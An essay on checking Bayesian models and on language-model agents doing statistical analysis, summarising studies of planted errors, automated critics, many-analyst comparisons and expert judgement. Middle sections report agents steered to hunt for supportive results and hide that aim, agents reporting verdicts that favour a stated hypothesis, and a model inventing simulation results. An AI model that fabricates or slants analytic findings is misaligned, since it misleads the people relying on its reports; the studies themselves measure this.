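Programmers usually test code by running it on small cases and comparing the output with what they expect. For a Bayesian program, such a unit test typically confirms that the code compiles, runs and returns finite numbers in the right format. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Jian Xu and colleagues compare unit tests with the checks that statisticians use. They planted 14 types of error in programs from ten families of models, including a Poisson likelihood for counts too variable for it, a missing variable, and an ordinary regression for data with outliers. All 20 faulty programs ran, and using ten datasets for each gave 200 cases.

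Their predictive checks mainly used the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros. They also used simulation-based calibration, the sampler diagnostics, and the held-out log predictive density, which they compared with that of a known correct program. They also tried substitutes for the correct program, because an analyst with real data doesn't have one.

| Checks used | Errors detected | False alarms on correct programs |
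|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out density alone, against the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks, diagnostics and simulation-based calibration | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus held-out density against a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus held-out density against the best of several standard models | 78% | 2% |
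| Predictive checks, diagnostics and held-out density against the correct program | 88% | 2% |

The detection rates achievable in practice are 62% to 78%, because reaching 88% requires knowing the right answer in advance. Simulation-based calibration flagged wrong programs no more often than correct ones, as expected of a test that never uses the real data. It remains useful for finding faults in a sampler. Most detections came from comparing the model with data, through either a test quantity or a score.

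The improvement from 62% to 78% came from fitting a small library of standard models and checking whether any of them predicted better. This is close to Schervish's advice to widen the set, and it is easy to automate. It works only when the library contains a model that predicts better than the program under test.

A false alarm rate of 2% makes a warning much more informative than a pass. Suppose 30 of 100 programs are wrong. With a detection rate of 62%, the checks flag about 19 of the wrong programs and one or two of the 70 correct ones, so about 93% of the warnings are justified. But about 11 wrong programs pass, which is 14% of all passes. With a detection rate of 78%, that share would be 9%.

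The real false alarm rate may be higher for difficult models. Xu and colleagues left out mixtures and small neural networks because the sampler failed even on the correct versions, which the checks would therefore have flagged. Sampling also failed for the mixture in Dürr's outlier test.

Detection also varied by type of error. The checks caught nearly all the wrong likelihoods and missing variables, but only 56% of the programs that assumed constant noise when the noise level drifted over time. They caught the fewest, 26%, among programs that replaced the correct model's curve with a straight line cut off at the edge of the allowed range. Such a program can reproduce the mean, spread and maximum of the data fairly well, and nobody had chosen a test quantity that would show the difference.

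### Programs written from scratch

Planted errors might be easier to find than natural ones, so Xu and colleagues also had nine language models write programs from neutral descriptions. Each model wrote 45 programs covering nine kinds of task. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran. The researchers judged each program by comparing its held-out predictions with those of a correct program. The misspecification rates mentioned earlier ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o mini, with GPT-5.1 at 34%. Unit tests flagged none of the misspecified programs.

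Much stronger models have appeared since, and their misspecification rates may well be lower. But even within this group, newer models were not always better. 24% of the programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro were misspecified, compared with 17% from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The descriptions also gave no hint of the right distribution. A human statistician told only that the data were daily counts might also start with a Poisson model, and would find the problem on looking at the data, though Xu and colleagues did not test this with any statisticians.

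A failed check does not supply a better model. Borsboom and Haig (2013) point out in *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church* that revising a model also involves reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, which Gelman and Shalizi's account leaves out. Language models can now do some of this reasoning. Xu and colleagues gave them up to three attempts to repair each faulty program, with different kinds of feedback. The diagnostic feedback described the problem in plain words without naming a remedy, for example that the spread of the data was far outside what the model predicted.

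| Feedback | Repaired, programs written from scratch | Repaired, planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical diagnostics | 84% | 46% |
| Review by another language model | 71% | not tested |
| General checklist for Bayesian analysis | 63% | not tested |
| Summary of the data | 46% | not tested |
| None, only a request for a corrected version | 46% | 36% |
| Unit test results | 36% | 27% |

The figures for programs written from scratch combine 98 programs by the seven more capable language models. The figures for planted errors come from 228 attempts by weaker and stronger models, on errors that nobody could find by reading the code without seeing the data.

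Unit tests did worse than no feedback. On the planted errors, a language model repaired the program without feedback but not with the test results in 29 cases, and did the reverse in ten. Language models apparently left wrong programs unchanged because they were told that all tests had passed. The harm was common but not universal, as two Gemini models repaired more planted errors with unit tests than without feedback. The 36% may even be too high, because only two of the nine results for programs written from scratch exceed it, and four are zero.

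The advantage of diagnostics over a language model reviewer was smaller and less certain (p = 0.029). The benefit of diagnostics also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired all of its own faulty programs without feedback and 71% with diagnostics, although this rests on only a few programs. A correct diagnosis helps only a modeller who knows how to act on it. GPT-5.1 repaired 33% of the planted errors without feedback and 92% with diagnostics, while the much weaker DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B repaired none under any condition.

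The 84% may also be optimistic for real work, because Xu and colleagues' definition of the check that ends the repair loop includes the comparison with the correct program. Without that comparison, the loop would sometimes stop at a program that was still wrong.

### Models that pass and are still wrong

Predictions that are too wide can hide an error. Suppose half the observations come from a group with mean 0 and half from a group with mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that ignores the groups can fit one normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2.2. This matches the mean and standard deviation of the data as a whole, so the model passes checks on both. But its 95% interval for a new member of the first group is −2.4 to 6.4, and the correct interval is −2 to 2. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the checks missed a fifth of the programs that ignored groups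 in this way.

A check of each group's mean would expose the error. The held-out score would also expose it if the analyst had the correct model for comparison, because that model's average log predictive density is 0.8 higher. Predictive checks and scores therefore complement each other, since a check can reveal a problem when no better model is available, and a score can show that a better model exists even if nobody has thought of the right check.

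Neither can distinguish models that make the same predictions. Suppose a survey measures sleep and mood, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.6. In one model, sleep affects mood:

mood = 0.6 × sleep + noise

In the other, mood affects sleep:

sleep = 0.6 × mood + noise

If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both models, they imply the same joint distribution of sleep and mood. Every test quantity and every held-out score will therefore be the same for both, however many people take the survey. But if a clinic gets its patients to sleep one standard deviation longer, the first model predicts that mood will rise by 0.6 and the second that it won't change. An experiment could distinguish between the models, and knowledge of how sleep works might too.

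The simulated students in the first section posed a related problem, because the weaker ones were more likely to receive the treatment. A model with a separate average and spread for each group could have reproduced both groups' exam scores well and passed checks on them, but the difference between the two averages would still not have been the effect of the treatment. Gelman and Shalizi warn that even a model that passes every possible check is still open to criticism, because modern Bayesian models contain many quantities that nobody can observe.

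### Whether choosing the test quantity needs a person

In their 2013 reply to Kruschke, Gelman and Shalizi imagined programming an artificial intelligence to do Bayesian data analysis. They thought inference would be no problem, and they could just about imagine the system building larger models from a stock of parts. But they could not see how it would carry out predictive checks without a "homunculus" inside it to judge the discrepancies between the model's predictions and the data, though they were interested in automating this step.

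*RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2026) avoids the choice by having a small language model write PyMC programs and applying seven fixed checks to each. Five test whether the sampler worked properly, and the other two test whether the leave-one-out score exists and is reliable. A program that passes five of the seven is eligible, and *RefineStat* selects the eligible program with the best score. None of the checks compares a feature of the data with the model's predictions, so the Poisson program for the helpline would easily pass them. A negative binomial program with the right variance should score about 0.38 higher per count and would easily beat it, but only if the language model had written one. Otherwise *RefineStat* could select the Poisson program with nothing to indicate that it was wrong.

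The alternative is to let a language model choose the test quantities. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) is by a group that includes the builders of the PyMC system described earlier. It gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the dataset and the code of a model, but not the data. GPT-4 Turbo proposed 24 test quantities and wrote each as a short Python function. Ordinary software then calculated the p-values.

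Separating the two jobs limits false criticism. If 24 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct model would fail at least one of them 71% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied each p-value by the number of tests, a standard correction. In simulations, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false alarm rate, the method also found more real faults than a fixed check of the mean and variance, because its test quantities suited the model. For example, when a model wrongly used a normal distribution instead of one with heavier tails, the method proposed measuring the weight of the tails.

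Asking a language model for criticism without such tests worked much less well. Li and colleagues simulated radon levels that depended on uranium and on the floor of the house, added two irrelevant variables, and fitted a model that left out the floor. Of 20 criticisms from CriticAL, five were statistically significant, and four of those identified the floor. A language model that was simply asked what was wrong, given the data and the fitted model's predictions, gave general advice to expand the fitted model. Revisions based on this advice often added every variable, including the irrelevant ones.

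Many of CriticAL's test quantities compared parts of the data, such as the spread of radon levels in basements and on the first floor. Checks of this kind catch a model whose predictions are too wide. On real datasets with models written by experts, revisions based on the criticism beat the original model by more than two standard errors 82% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same score to pick the best of many revisions and to report its performance, which risks the overfitting described earlier. In a direct comparison, CriticAL won by this margin on 53% of the datasets, and a critic that saw only the code won on 29%.

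CriticAL also missed some simple faults. For a dataset on mesquite bushes, the model could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative. The critic was given neither the data nor the predictions, and it often failed to suggest a transformation that would prevent this. A person looking at a plot would probably have noticed the problem, but people also overlook things, such as the odd floor codes in the real radon data. No study here compares statisticians and language models on the same task of choosing test quantities, so it is unclear which would miss more.

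A newer system uses this kind of critic without a person choosing the checks. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), agents designed psychology experiments, ran them on people recruited online, and wrote models of the results. In each round, a critic based on CriticAL proposed eight test quantities, and another agent wrote new models in response to the significant ones. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 for two of the three topics and on Gemini 3.8 Flash for the third. On all three, their models predicted people's answers better than the leading published theories. For one topic, Prystawski and colleagues confirmed this with 1,108 new participants, and two of the three machine-written models clearly beat the best starting model.

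The winning models were complicated. The model for judging which sequence of coin tosses looks more random had 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each participant, while the largest starting model had seven in total. Some of this complexity was unnecessary. In a game about guessing which picture a speaker means, removing the first five mechanisms made almost no difference, and one of them depended on whether a picture was in colour, although all of them were. Repeated criticism may encourage such additions. The critic reported any result with a p-value below 0.05, and a correct model given eight independent tests would fail at least one about a third of the time.

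Prystawski and colleagues also concede that models like these may predict well without giving psychologists a satisfying explanation. Their critic had no test for that, and it is hard to see how anyone could write such a test as a function of the data.

Choosing test quantities for familiar statistical faults therefore no longer seems to require a person. But finding the ones that matter for a particular decision requires knowing what the decision is. Gelman and Shalizi want tests for errors that would spoil the specific conclusions an analyst intends to draw. CriticAL gave its language model the dataset's description, its columns and the code, but not the purpose of the analysis. Stating the purpose would take one sentence, and a current language model could probably use that information.

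In the survey of Bangladeshi wells, a good automatic checker would have flagged the households that the model predicted badly. It could also have found that better-fitting models led to the same advice, once somebody had specified that the purpose was to decide what to do about the wells.

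## How much analysts disagree, human and machine

A model that passes its checks is rarely the only one that would. Another analyst, or the same agent on another day, might exclude different records, choose a different likelihood, pass the same checks and reach a different conclusion. Calling an analysis reliable can mean that the same analyst gets the same answer again, that different analysts get the same answer, or that the answer is right. Each of these can hold without the other two. Suppose the true effect of a treatment is 10 points, and two analysts each carry out the analysis twice:

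| What holds | Analyst A's results | Analyst B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Each analyst repeats the same answer, but they disagree and both are wrong | 4 and 4 | 7 and 7 |
| They agree on average, but neither repeats an answer and both are wrong | 2 and 6 | 3 and 5 |
| A is right on average, but doesn't repeat an answer or agree with B | 8 and 12 | 3 and 5 |

With real data, nobody knows the true effect, so researchers can measure only whether analysts get the same answer when they repeat an analysis and whether they agree with each other. To measure correctness, researchers need problems with known answers.

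### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE*. The odds of a red card for players with dark skin were 11% lower in the lowest estimate and nearly three times as high in the highest. The results were not strongly associated with what the analysts had expected to find.

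Studies of this kind mostly use significance tests, but their lesson also applies to Bayesian analysis because the teams differed in choices that a Bayesian also has to make, such as which records to keep, which variables to adjust for and how to model the outcome. A posterior describes the uncertainty given one set of choices, so 29 Bayesian teams would have produced 29 different posteriors. Their priors would have added to the disagreement, as they did for the six psychologists in Amsterdam.

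Counting significant results can exaggerate how much analysts disagree, and a Bayesian report would avoid this. Suppose two teams both estimate an effect of 0.2, with standard errors of 0.100 and 0.105. Their p-values are 0.046 and 0.057, so only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level. With flat priors, their posterior probabilities of a positive effect are 97.7% and 97.2%. But odds ratios of 0.89 and 2.93 would differ widely however they were reported.

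### The same prompt, run again

A language model can analyse the same data from scratch any number of times, which a person seldom does. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six language models a task that a junior analyst might get. The models had to combine 12 yearly files of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, and regress this rate on the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran the task ten times for each of 48 combinations of model, prompt style and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

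Runs with identical settings could produce different slopes, some positive and some negative, even at temperature zero, where one might expect identical output. Most runs found no clear relationship, as did a human analyst, but a few would have reported one. The estimates fell into clusters, apparently because the runs prepared the data differently. They differed in which record they counted as a first appointment and in how they handled missing department names, and some left out whole files.

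Sampler diagnostics such as R-hat would not reveal these differences, because the runs had prepared different datasets and each regression could be sound for the dataset it used. The language models in this test wrote their code without seeing its output, so agents that can inspect their results may be more consistent.

### Thousands of machine analysts

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the football study with agents and added two datasets, one from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers and one from American election surveys that included questions about television news. For each dataset they fixed the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. For football, it was the difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin. This prevented the agents from disagreeing merely because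 they had answered different questions, as human teams sometimes do.

They used four language models and five prompts. One prompt was neutral. In another they told the agent to expect the hypothesis to be false, and in a third to expect it to be true. In the other two they told it to search for the analysis that most supported the hypothesis, and in the stronger of these they also told it to hide this aim in its report. They then used another language model to read the full record of each run and reject analyses with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand.

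Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed this review. The reviewer rejected 53% to 57% of the runs with an instruction to search for support, and 21% to 23% of those without one. Rejection rates also varied by language model, from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder. The reviewer was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been lenient towards analyses that resembled its own.

The accepted analyses still disagreed widely, with estimates for television news ranging from negative to positive. The prompt also had a large effect on the conclusions. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the prompt with a hidden aim than under the sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Removing the rejected runs narrowed these differences but did not eliminate them. Merely telling an agent what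 to expect had a modest effect.

In a further test, the agents received the written method of one of the 29 football teams and could depart from it if they saw a reason to. Their estimates clustered around that team's original estimate. A detailed plan can remove much of the disagreement, but if the plan is wrong, everyone who follows it will agree on a wrong answer.

### Whether bias enters the estimates or the verdict

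Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated analysts' estimates from the verdicts drawn from them. They used survey data that 73 human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each did the whole analysis 20 times under each of three prompts. With a neutral prompt, the agents' estimates were broadly similar to those of 20 randomly drawn human teams. Claude Code fitted 1,058 models in its 20 runs, Codex 359, and the human teams 342.

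One of the other prompts told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. This hardly changed either agent's average estimate. The number of runs in which the agent declared support for the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance.

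The third prompt told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex declared support in five runs, up from three. Claude Code's bias was almost entirely in its verdicts rather than its estimates.

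Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, for example that at least four of six outcomes had to show a significant negative effect. With the instruction to select results, only eight did. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because 12 plans lacked a rule and 18 runs reached a supportive verdict, so at least six of those runs had a rule in their plans. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. A rule written in advance helps only if somebody applies it, and ordinary software could apply one as simple as counting outcomes.

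The human teams showed the opposite pattern. Teams with anti-immigration views had a more negative average estimate than neutral teams (−0.013 against −0.001 standard deviations), but the same number in each group, two of 24, concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief alone could change an agent's conclusions. They gave Claude Code one of two opposing beliefs on each of four questions, including the one about immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Pro- and anti-immigration agents reported effects on welfare support that differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points for a one-point increase in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 human teams with such views, the difference was 2.8 points. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries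 and years, so that any remaining relationship was accidental, the agents' reported effects still differed by 0.8 points.

Several differences in design may explain why the two studies disagree:

| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One belief against none | Two opposing beliefs |
| Statement of the belief | Once, at the start | At the start, with a reminder before each round |
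| Procedure | The agent writes its own plan and carries it out | Ten rounds of ten models, each designed after seeing the earlier results |
| Estimate that the researchers compare | Average of all the models | One model that the agent picks from the 100 |

In the first of the ten rounds, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results, which fits what Alizadeh and colleagues found. The difference grew from round to round, and again when the agents chose which model to report. For example, two agents saw almost the same negative association in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Repeated chances to react to the results probably matter most, but nobody has varied these features one at a time.

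A language model from another company passed 137 of 160 reported analyses, and a majority of three human reviewers with PhD-level training passed 31 of a sample of 40. The human and machine verdicts agreed on 28 of these 40. This is weak evidence that the machine reviewer was accurate, because both passed most analyses and would have agreed on roughly 60% to 70% by chance. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the model that the agent had picked, so they could not tell that it had tried 99 others.

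### Choosing a valid procedure

When analysts estimate the same quantity and disagree, some of them must be wrong, but the disagreement does not identify which. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) therefore built P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis tests with answer keys. The tasks come from published papers in economics and biology and from teaching materials in biostatistics. An agent receives a question and a dataset, which sometimes contains deliberately added faults, and must choose a procedure, calculate a p-value and decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The keys come from reference analyses that the researchers ran and experts then audited.

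GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 92.9% of attempts on the easier tasks and 58.3% on the harder ones, where tossing a coin would score 50%. A stricter score also required its p-value to be close to the reference value. To compare two p-values, the researchers converted each to

z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, and required the two z values to differ by less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.03, anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 counts as correct. By this standard GPT-5.4 scored 64.7% on the easier tasks and 30.5% on the harder ones. Nearly half of its right conclusions on the harder tasks therefore came with a p-value that was not close to the reference, so some of them were probably luck.

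Most of the mistakes were errors of judgement. In one task about tumours, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme points that could distort a linear regression, but used the regression anyway and reported a false discovery. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of such points, found no significant association. The researchers also trained a small language model on simulated tests and examined its 213 remaining failures. In 78 it had specified the wrong statistical model or design, and in 65 it had mishandled faults in the data. They found no case in which it had set up the right analysis but got the p-value wrong.

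These scores need some caution because several procedures may be defensible for one question, but the key contains the result of only one. If the majority's conclusion had been the key for the football data, the 29 human teams would have scored 69%. The comparison did not include human statisticians, and newer language models may do better. P-Bench also covers only significance tests. The closest Bayesian figures are the misspecification rates of 15% to 47% in the previous section.

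### Updating beliefs without a sampler

Another test, in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), fixes the statistical model and measures only whether a language model can calculate the posterior. An invented protein belongs to one of eight classes. The language model receives the prior, the exact distributions that determine the likelihood, and the results of up to six experiments, and must give the posterior probability of each class. If there were only two classes, A and B, equally likely at first, a result four times as likely under A as under B would raise the probability of A to 80%. A second result three times as likely under B as under A would lower it to 57%.

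The researchers first made five language models answer without writing out any reasoning. The answers soon diverged from the correct posterior. The newer models often identified the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability. They also used these beliefs to choose the next experiment, and ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculation did.

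Three of the five models could also reason before answering, and when they did, their posteriors were nearly exact. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips. One of these models, Gemma 4 31B, chose experiments well enough to match the exact Bayesian procedure.

Reasoning was not enough when the likelihood had no formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes made up the results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. A reader who sees only the final probabilities cannot tell invented results from real ones, so the record of the code and its output is essential.

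Filbry and colleagues also asked for probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating exceeding different thresholds. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for most of the rules and language models they tested. Within a single conversation, Gemini's answers contradicted one another in 10% of scenarios and Gemma's in one of 30. A system that collects probabilities in separate calls may therefore get a set that no single prior could produce.

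An agent that has a complete model and can run code can already calculate a posterior well. P-Bench and the New Brunswick records suggest that most of the errors and disagreements arise earlier, in choosing the model and preparing the data.

### Reporting many analyses and filtering them

When several choices are reasonable, an analyst can fit every combination of them and report all the results, which is called a multiverse analysis. The logs from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* provide a large one for immigration, with 4,392 models that passed the machine review. The middle 95% of their estimates spanned 0.040, while the average 95% confidence interval from a single model was 0.014 wide. For this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

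Miao and colleagues use such a collection to measure how unusual a reported result t is. They call the measure an m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results ≤ t) and (share of results ≥ t)

If human teams had picked their analyses at random from the collection, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, possibly because some teams selected striking results. But agents produced the collection, and about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had tried, so some human results may look extreme only because the agents' analyses covered too narrow a range.

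A multiverse can also contain models that nobody should take seriously. Riha, Siccha and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis*, remove these with the checks described in earlier sections. For each model they calculate Δ, its leave-one-out log predictive density minus that of the best model, along with the standard error of this difference. A model stays if

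Δ + 2 × standard error ≥ 0

which means that its predictions are not clearly worse than the best model's. They also use posterior predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and a diagnostic for whether the leave-one-out score is itself reliable.

Their main example is a trial of an epilepsy drug, with 236 seizure counts. They began with 24 models that combined a Poisson or negative binomial likelihood with different adjustment variables and priors. The models' estimates differed even on whether the drug reduced or increased seizures. Seven models passed the filter, and their estimates of the drug's effect were much more alike. A posterior predictive check showed that the Poisson distribution did not suit the data.

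They then expanded the seven models to 175, mainly by adding terms for differences between patients, visits or single observations. At first, the filter kept only models with unreliable scores. More careful computation left 86 models, some of which predicted very badly. The filter rejects a model with Δ = −15 and a standard error of 5 but keeps one with Δ = −60 and a standard error of 35, because the second score is so uncertain. Here the uncertainty came mostly from two patients with extreme seizure counts.

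Software found those two patients, but the decision to keep them depended on medical judgement. Dropping them would have removed the problem, but Riha and colleagues had no evidence of a recording error, and according to an earlier analysis of the trial, deleting extreme observations had "no clinical basis". They therefore required the models to cope with these patients, which left 29 models.

A person also has to decide which choices belong in the multiverse, and to rule out models that would give the wrong causal answer before filtering begins, because a filter based on prediction can't do this. Suppose the drug worked by raising the level of some substance in the blood, and the trial had measured that level during treatment. Adjusting for it would probably improve the predictions of seizures but would also hide much of the drug's benefit. The filter would favour the adjusted models, and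 the models that passed might give similar estimates of the effect, all far too small.

Agents make it easy to produce hundreds of analyses, but someone has to sort them. Balaji and colleagues built software that reads the code and reports from many machine analyses, finds the points where they diverge, and groups the alternatives at each point. People then judge which alternatives are acceptable. The display links each alternative to its code but does not show how it would change the result, so that reviewers can't choose an alternative because it gives the answer they prefer.

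## When to automate and when to keep an expert

Asking people to judge which machine-written analyses are acceptable makes sense if they judge better than software does. Since the 1950s, psychologists have collected evidence on who judges better, and for one kind of problem it favours simple rules. People might also be needed because they have information the software lacks, because whoever relies on a model should understand it, or because somebody has to answer for the result.

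### Consistency and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with formulas as ways of using the facts of a case to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will recover. About 20 such comparisons existed at the time. In 1996, Grove and Meehl drew on 136 in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, and the formulas almost always did at least as well as the experts.

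*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formula did better in 63 studies, the expert did better in eight, and the two were about equal in 65, according to the University of Minnesota lecture notes *Personality Measurement Clinstix*. The experts' training and experience made no measurable difference. The formula's lead was larger when the experts had also interviewed the person.

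One likely reason is that a formula treats the same facts in the same way every time. Suppose the judgements an expert would make by always weighing the facts in their usual way correlate at 0.50 with the outcome. If mood and tiredness add random variation with a quarter of the variance of those judgements, the correlation falls to 0.50/√1.25 = 0.45. A formula that merely copied the expert's usual weights would restore it to 0.50.

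This supports using a fixed rule for any modelling choice that comes up often and has a checkable result, such as which default prior to use or which models to filter out. It gives much less support to using language model agents. Agents with identical prompts can reach different answers, so they lack the consistency of a formula and in this respect are more like clinicians.

Meehl also gave the best-known objection to relying on formulas. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. The only consistent feature of the eight studies in which experts beat the formula was that the experts had more data.

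People see too many broken-leg exceptions to the formula. Suppose that in 100 cases an expert correctly overrules the formula for two real exceptions, but also overrules it on a hunch in ten others. If the formula was right in seven of those ten, the expert loses seven correct predictions through hunches and gains three. Even with the two real exceptions, the expert ends up with two fewer correct predictions than the formula alone.

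A language model changes this argument because it can read a note about the broken leg. The agent that noticed the odd floor codes in the radon data found something like a broken leg without help. But a model can only find such a fact if someone has written it down or it has left a trace in the data.

### What the data leave out

Stanford's *Working with AI*, a chapter from a statistics course, compares basketball players' scores after at least three days of rest with their scores after at most one. The rested players scored fewer points, and the difference was highly significant. But bench players, who score less, rest more because they don't play every game. Comparing each player with himself gave an average difference of less than one point on a composite measure of performance. Both calculations were correct, and an analyst can only choose between them by knowing why some players rest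 more.

The general argument is that the same data can fit several questions, several causal explanations and several views of which mistakes matter most, so no calculation from those data alone can choose among them. In the chapter's other example, software predicts graduates' earnings from facts about their colleges. Dropping every college that has no average score for the SAT, an entrance test, removes community colleges, trade schools and most for-profit colleges. The model then covers a narrower set of colleges than the user probably asked about, and its score on held-out data does not show this.

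The costs of mistakes are missing too. Let p be the posterior probability that a drug works, A the loss from approving a useless drug, and R the loss from rejecting a good one. Approval has an expected loss of (1 − p)A and rejection one of pR, so approval is better when

p > A / (A + R)

If approving a useless drug is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, a drug should be approved only if the posterior probability that it works is above 0.90. If it is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 0.98. A drug with a posterior probability of 0.95 would be approved under the first ratio and rejected under the second, so the decision depends on a ratio that the trial did not measure.

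An agent can look up facts that are missing from the data, so a person doesn't always have to supply them. Any current language model has probably read enough about basketball to know that stars play more often, and it can read a codebook faster than a person can. An agent could also find out what losses other people have accepted in similar decisions, but it still couldn't know whether a particular regulator or company wants the same trade-off. It would have to ask someone who knows what they want, though that person wouldn't need to be a statistician.

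How much an agent needs from its user also depends on the agent. The Stanford chapter cites a 2025 study by Ruta and colleagues in which ChatGPT got 32.5% of statistical inferences right with a bare prompt, 81.3% when the prompt named the test, and 92.5% when it also listed the assumptions to check. Most of the difficulty was in choosing the test. Today's models would need less help with that, since choosing a test can be learned from a textbook.

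### Understanding the model

*Alchemize*, a May 2026 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a PyMC project in which a language model translates a statistical model into faster code and revises that code until its log densities and gradients match the original's. The author, who signs as Bob, calls unreliable sampling the biggest obstacle to using Bayesian models and suggests that agents could carry out the workflow that guards against it.

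The first commenter thought this was backwards. In their view, if unreliability is the problem, the solution is "HUMAN UNDERSTANDING", and handing the work to language models helps to destroy science, which is a human activity. The underlying argument is that people who rely on a model should be able to explain why its conclusions follow, which they can't do if they have delegated the thinking.

One reply compared language models to photocopiers, arguing that scholars lost something when they stopped copying texts by hand but that the trade was worth it. The writer already pieced together code from case studies, manuals and old forum threads, then tested the result on simulated data. A language model could help with many of those steps while a person supervised. Another commenter pointed out that people who have their code translated still need to understand the statistics, and give up only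 the understanding of a low-level programming language that most users never wanted to learn. But the commenter doubted that the translation was reliable, because two programs that match on some inputs may not match on all of them.

Bob said that he used language models together with human understanding. For example, Claude had written a function to compute effective sample size for chains of unequal length, which was easy to review because he could compare it with Stan's existing function. This case was favourable because a trusted version already existed. In the project's planned next step, the user would describe the model without a PyMC program, so there would be no such reference to check against.

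No analyst understands everything they use. A commenter on *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a 2024 post about beginners and their assistants, recalled postdocs who refused to use Stan because it was a black box, though they presumably used linear algebra libraries they hadn't written. The post itself makes a similar point about people: a human consultant is a black box too, and leaving a choice entirely to a person is also a design choice, which usually makes problems harder to find because nobody has specified what to look for.

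A user can treat the sampler as a black box if its diagnostics are good and it recovers known values from simulated data. But the user has to know when the assumptions that drive the conclusion stop holding. A shop that has compared its forecasts with actual sales for two years has a reason to trust them even if nobody can explain them. A company planning its first drug trial has no such record, so it has to rely mostly on understanding the assumptions.

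### Answering for the prior

Drug trials also show what regulators expect. On 12 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The non-binding guidance says the sponsor, usually the drug's maker, should specify the full prior before the trial and justify it in the protocol.

If the prior borrows information from earlier studies, the sponsor should list the sources it used and the ones it left out, with reasons, and include evidence that casts doubt on the drug. The sponsor should also state how many patients' worth of information the prior contains, plan analyses with other reasonable priors, and simulate what happens if the prior and the new data conflict. The final report should include the code and the random seeds.

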